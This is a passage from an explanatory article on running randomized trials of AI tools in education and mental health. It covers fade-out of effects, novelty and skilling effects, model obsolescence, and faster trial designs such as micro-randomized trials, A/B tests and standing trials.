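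Many chatbots fall outside these medical rules because companies sell them for general use or "wellness" rather than treatment. The rules' coverage may change. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration is considering how to oversee mental health tools that use generative AI, and that several states have passed laws on chatbots in clinical care.

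Some researchers already monitor participants closely. Kirk and colleagues put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, which participants used only to report technical problems. In a pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that nobody needed further contact.

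Such safeguards can make a trial less informative about ordinary use. If staff step in whenever a participant seems in danger, the trial measures the effect of a chatbot with human supervision, which most users don't have. Excluding people with a history of psychosis or suicide attempts protects them, but then the trial can't show whether the chatbot is safe for them. Researchers should report how often staff intervened and whom they excluded, and a company should not cite such a trial as evidence that the excluded people can safely use its product alone.

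## How long to follow users, and what to do when the model changes

Many AI trials end within a few weeks; the trial by MIT and OpenAI, for example, lasted 28 days. The effect may keep changing after the last test or survey, which is a reason to run longer trials. But the developer may also replace the model before the results come out, which is a reason to run faster ones.

### Fade-out

In education research, fade-out is the shrinking of an effect after a programme ends. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) measures it by comparing the later effect with the first one on the same skill. If a tutor raises mathematics scores by 0.30 SD at the end of a course and by 0.10 SD a year later, 67% of the effect has faded.

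They combined 87 randomized trials of programmes for children and adolescents, from reading lessons to drug prevention. The trials come from reviews published by 2020, so none of them tested a modern chatbot. The average effect was 0.30 SD when the programmes ended, 0.21 SD six to twelve months later and 0.07 SD after one to two years. Their best forecast for six to twelve months is

later effect = 0.46 × effect at the end + 0.06

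An effect of 0.30 SD would therefore shrink to about 0.20 SD. The constant of 0.06 SD may reflect benefits that the first test missed. The forecast for any one programme is very uncertain because the persistence rate, which averaged 0.46, varied between trials with an SD of 0.24. A programme's rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to more than 0.90. Students' age, the programme's length and the skill it targeted explained little of this variation. Of 199 effects above 0.20 SD, only 37 had not shrunk a year later.

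An effect can fade even if nobody forgets anything. *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements* reports that the programme's effect fell from 0.33 to 0.22 SD because both groups kept improving but the comparison group improved faster. Some researchers welcome this "catch-up", but Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) disagree, because the comparison group shows what the children in the programme would have achieved without it. Once the comparison group has caught up, the programme no longer makes a difference to those children's scores. Similarly, an AI tutor that taught fractions in October would have no remaining effect in May if the rest of the year group had mastered them by then.

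Good teaching afterwards does not reliably preserve the gain either. Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026, *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs*) found that the effects of an early mathematics curriculum faded faster at trial sites where students learned more in the following year. But a faded effect can still have some value. Bailey and colleagues found 29 programmes whose researchers had measured outcomes in adulthood, and the average benefit there was still about 0.05 SD.

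Longer follow-up also requires a larger trial. Researchers who randomize individuals need about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 SD. By the formula above, that effect would shrink to 0.15 SD after six to twelve months, and the same chance of detecting it would require about 1,400 people who are still willing to take a test.

### Novelty, habit and skill

Fade-out starts when the help stops, but many people will keep their AI tools, and its effect can also change while they use it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate these changes by comparing people with different histories. In this invented example, doctors diagnose patients in the sixth month of a trial:

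| Doctors' history | Correct diagnoses in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 70% |
| Get the AI for the first time | 82% |
| Have had the AI for six months | 78% |
| Had the AI until now, then lose it | 66% |

The immediate effect is 82 − 70, a gain of 12 points. The habituation effect, which is the change with repeated use, is 78 − 82, a loss of four points. Added together, they give the AI's total effect after six months, a gain of eight points. The skilling effect, which compares doctors who have just lost the AI with doctors who never had it, is 66 − 70, a loss of four points.

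A novelty effect is an early gain that fades with habituation. Habituation can also be positive, for instance if doctors learn when to distrust the AI. A negative skilling effect is a delayed harm that researchers can detect only if they take the AI away from some users. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people, and only 51 dealt with changes over repeated use.

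### AI trials with a delayed test

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes retested students after a week. The lead of the group allowed to use AI fell from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9, or 54% of the original. In standard deviations (SD), it fell only from 0.28 to 0.21, because scores were less spread out on the second test. The 95% interval for the later effect runs from about −0.02 to 0.44 SD, so the trial can't show whether any of the gain faded, or how much.

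Students who had the chatbot write for them handed in essays 1.50 SD better than the comparison group's. A week later, writing without AI, they scored 0.14 SD below that group. Only about seven students used AI purely in this way, and they chose to, so the later figure is weak evidence of harm. But the contrast is a reason not to forecast from work done with AI, since the formula for fade-out assumes that both tests measure what people can do alone.

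*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025), a longer trial, randomly assigned 120 Brazilian business students to study a topic with ChatGPT or without AI, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored lower, with 57.5% correct against 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD with a margin of about ±0.44. Judging from the statistics, only about 85 students took the test, so about 29% were missing. The result would fail the WWC's cautious attrition limit if the groups' loss rates differed by more than about four percentage points. The delayed score also doesn't show whether the ChatGPT users learned less initially or forgot faster.

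Two other trials had conflicting results on whether chatbots have lasting effects. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a 400-person trial, a reflective conversation with an AI raised intellectual humility by about 0.41 SD relative to the control group, and the effect was the same 14 days later. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) followed up more than 2,000 people in the United States, India and Singapore who had examined claims with a chatbot, links or static material. After a week, none of the three had a significant benefit, and the chatbot group showed signs of decline. An apparent lasting effect in the United States disappeared once the researchers adjusted for people having seen some test items before. Researchers who repeat a test should therefore use new questions.

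All of these delays are shorter than six months, the point at which Watts, Hart and Bailey's follow-ups begin. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a longer period. It uses extra questions that a learning platform assigned at random to check what students remembered. Scores on supervised checks fell after ChatGPT's release, especially for word problems, which students could easily give to a chatbot. Since the study compares students before and after the release, other changes over those years could have contributed. Etchie and Taiwo (2026), in *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School*, propose following users of an AI platform through high school and beyond, but have no results yet.

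A sensible plan is to test students without AI when the trial ends, again after a few months, and then through the exams they take anyway. If money is short, the test at the end of the trial is the one to keep, because Watts and colleagues found in both studies that the effect at the end was the best predictor of the later effect. Those studies covered programmes that researchers expected to help, so the finding is a poor guide to delayed harm.

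### The argument from obsolescence

Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, call educational AI a "moving intervention", because the model, the interface and the way schools use them can all change during a trial. A sceptic could turn this into an argument against long trials:

1. A tool's effect depends on the version of the model.
2. A good trial takes a year or more.
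3. By then, nobody can get that version.
4. Therefore the result can't guide any decision.

The first premise is clearly true of work done with AI. In METR's pilot, people with the newer of two models worked about 1.8 times as fast. The premise is less clearly true of learning. In the Turkish high school, giving the same model different instructions seems to have prevented most of the harm, whereas greater accuracy alone might not have.

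Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, also kept the AI the same and changed how students used it. Over seven weeks, one group of statistics students answered questions that the AI adapted to them, another answered a fixed set without feedback, and a third asked the AI whatever they liked. The groups averaged 78, 75 and 67 out of 100, respectively, on the final test. The gap between the first and third groups was 0.92 SD, with a margin of about ±0.53. The size of this gap is doubtful because the analysis covers only 89 students and excludes those who did not follow the procedures. The study also had no group without AI. The fixed questions worked almost as well as the adaptive ones, which suggests that recalling the material mattered more than how well the AI responded.

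Students can't learn from a better model if they rarely open it, as happened with Khanmigo in Tennessee. None of these trials randomly assigned learners to an old or a new model and then tested them without it, so they don't rule out that a much better model would change how much people learn.

The second premise wrongly combines two kinds of delay. Researchers can speed up recruitment, analysis and publication, and some trials are short. The Tennessee trial of NUMI needed only one lesson and a test a week later. But with any method, researchers must wait a year to learn a tool's effect after a year.

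The third premise is often true. In a November 2026 paper on training therapists, the feedback came from Llama-2, which was released in 2023. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites interviews with 16 people who have run AI trials. They describe changes in the models and in what users already do with AI, so a result can go out of date even if the product stays the same.

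An old result can still be informative, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises hold. Suppose a trial's margin of error is ±0.10 SD, and each update raises or lowers the true effect by a random amount with an SD of 0.05. The margin of error for the current version's effect is then ±0.14 SD after one update and ±0.22 SD after four, so the result loses value gradually. Harrison and colleagues add that teaching features such as adaptive practice change more slowly than models, and that the teaching aim changes more slowly still. A trial that compares hints with full answers will therefore stay useful for longer than one that compares two brands of chatbot.

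### Short trials run by teachers

Researchers have proposed several faster designs, each of which gives something up:

| Design | What it keeps | What it usually gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated short trials | Random assignment in ordinary classes | An outside test and long follow-up |
| Micro-randomized trial | Random assignment with very few people | A group that never has the tool |
| Platform A/B test | Random assignment with very many people | An outside test and a group without AI |
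| Standing trial | Long follow-up and a group without AI | A single fixed version of the tool |

Harrison and colleagues favour the first. Their example, from September 2026, combines 39 small trials that science teachers in England ran in their own classes. The trials tested Medly, an AI tutor for GCSEs, the exams that students there take at about 16. A website randomly assigned each student to revise with Medly or with any other resources they liked, and both groups were meant to revise this way for half an hour a week for four weeks. Some comparison students used other revision software, so the trials measured Medly's effect compared with ordinary revision.

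Students assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 on the final test, compared with 11.39 for the comparison group. The effect was 0.33 SD (95% interval 0.18 to 0.48), with gains in physics, chemistry and biology. Of the 929 students who started, 30.7% did not take the final test (27.7% of the Medly group and 33.2% of the comparison group). This 5.5-point gap exceeds the WWC's cautious limit, but the potential bias under the WWC's model is only about 0.06 SD, so typical attrition can't explain the result.

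The marking is a bigger concern. An AI marked the tests, then each class's own teacher checked the marks and could change them. The teachers may have known which students had used Medly. Medly users had also spent four weeks writing answers for an AI to mark, so they may have learned what kinds of answers get high marks from an AI. Medly paid for the evaluation. Using independent markers who did not know which group each student was in would remove most of this doubt without slowing the trial much.

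A four-week trial also can't show whether the gain lasts until the exam, which may be a year or two away. The fade-out formula predicts about 0.21 SD after six to twelve months, but it is based on programmes that lasted seven months on average.

Harrison and colleagues see this result as provisional and in need of replication with other students and newer versions. Repeating the trial would make the average effect more certain, but it would be much less useful for judging whether an update changed it. If next year's trial were equally precise, comparing the two years would probably detect only a change of 0.30 SD or more, which is almost as large as the effect itself. Researchers should also register the series of trials in advance, because otherwise a company could publish only the ones that went well.

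### Randomizing the same person many times

In a micro-randomized trial, researchers randomize each person again every time that person might get help. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) ran one with 25 trainee therapists, who practised aloud with simulated patients over five weeks. After each session, the software randomly chose whether to offer AI feedback, and whether to ask trainees to reflect on the whole session or on particular things they had said. A typical trainee was randomized after seven sessions.

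Trainees rated the combination of AI feedback and detailed reflection 5.9 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.6 for general reflection without feedback. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 2.3 points. But an automated measure of how well trainees asked questions fell in the session after they received the combination. This could easily be chance, since the combination was compared with three alternatives on four skills. The higher rating is uncertain too, because trainees rated only 91 of 171 sessions and a software fault affected 48% of sessions in the baseline condition.

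The design gets more information from each person, but it works best for effects that appear at once and soon pass. Wang and Baiocchi show that randomizing decision by decision gives biased answers when people adapt. Suppose that doctors who sometimes get AI advice come to rely on it, and their accuracy without it falls from 70% to 64%. If they are right 80% of the time with the advice, the trial will find a gain of 16 points. The gain over doctors who never had the AI is only ten points, because the other six come from the drop in unaided accuracy.

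### A/B tests and standing trials

In an A/B test, a platform randomly gives each user one of two versions. With 100,000 users, a company could probably detect a difference of 0.02 SD within weeks. It can also combine such a test with an older trial:

new version against no AI = old version against no AI + new version against old version

If a year-long trial found that the old version raised scores by 0.10 SD, and students using the new version score 0.03 SD higher than students using the old one, the new version's effect is about 0.13 SD. Adding the two results is valid only if both studies measure the same outcome in similar students after a similar time. Companies often measure clicks or time on the platform instead, and these can't be added to a gain in mathematics. A few weeks of testing also can't show whether the extra 0.03 SD is a novelty effect.

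A standing trial would keep running while the product changes. The closest design is Wang and Baiocchi's "stepped double wedge", in which some people always have the AI, some never do, some start at different dates and some stop at different dates. Researchers can then estimate all four effects in the doctors' example, but less precisely than in a two-group trial of the same size. With 6,000 students in two equal groups, they could probably detect effects as small as 0.07 SD. With five groups, a comparison between any two could detect only effects of about 0.11 SD or larger.

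Wang and Baiocchi tested the design in simulations and assumed that the algorithm stays the same. If a developer updates the model in January, comparing groups in the same month still gives a fair estimate of the new version's total effect for people with that history of use. The comparison no longer isolates habituation, because only long-term users had grown used to the old version. Researchers could separate habituation from the update's effect by keeping a random group on the old version for another term. The group without AI would be the hardest to maintain, because its members have to go without it for years and may turn to public chatbots. If the tool proves helpful, withholding it also becomes hard to justify.

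### Whether results carry over to other settings

A school that reads about a trial has different students and teachers from those in the trial, and often uses a different version of the tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration, and to state which people, tasks and settings they expect the result to hold for. Taken strictly, this would leave every other school with no evidence they could use. Harrison and colleagues would rather run many trials and study how widely the effects vary and why.

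Effects differ between places. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, the American participants showed no consistent effect, so the decline in the chatbot group must have come mainly from India and Singapore. Researchers can adjust for such differences if they know the cause. If a tutor helps only beginners, by 0.30 SD, the average effect will be 0.24 SD in a trial with 80% beginners and should be 0.06 SD in a school with 20%. But the cause is often unknown. Watts, Hart and Bailey had data on a dozen features of each programme and could barely predict which effects would last.

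A school might prefer to run its own pilot. If it gave the tutor to half of 100 students, the margin of error would be about ±0.39 SD. A large trial elsewhere might have a margin of ±0.10 SD, but the school would also be uncertain about how it differs from the schools in the trial. The large trial would still give the school a better estimate unless the tutor's true effect varies between schools with an SD of more than about 0.19. Effects after six to twelve months varied with an SD of 0.23 across the very different programmes that Watts, Hart and Bailey studied, and the effect of a single tutor should vary less than that between schools.

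A small pilot is more useful for checking the conditions a result depends on. A few weeks of logs from 100 students would show whether they use the tutor as much as the students in the trial did, and a short survey would show how many already use another chatbot.
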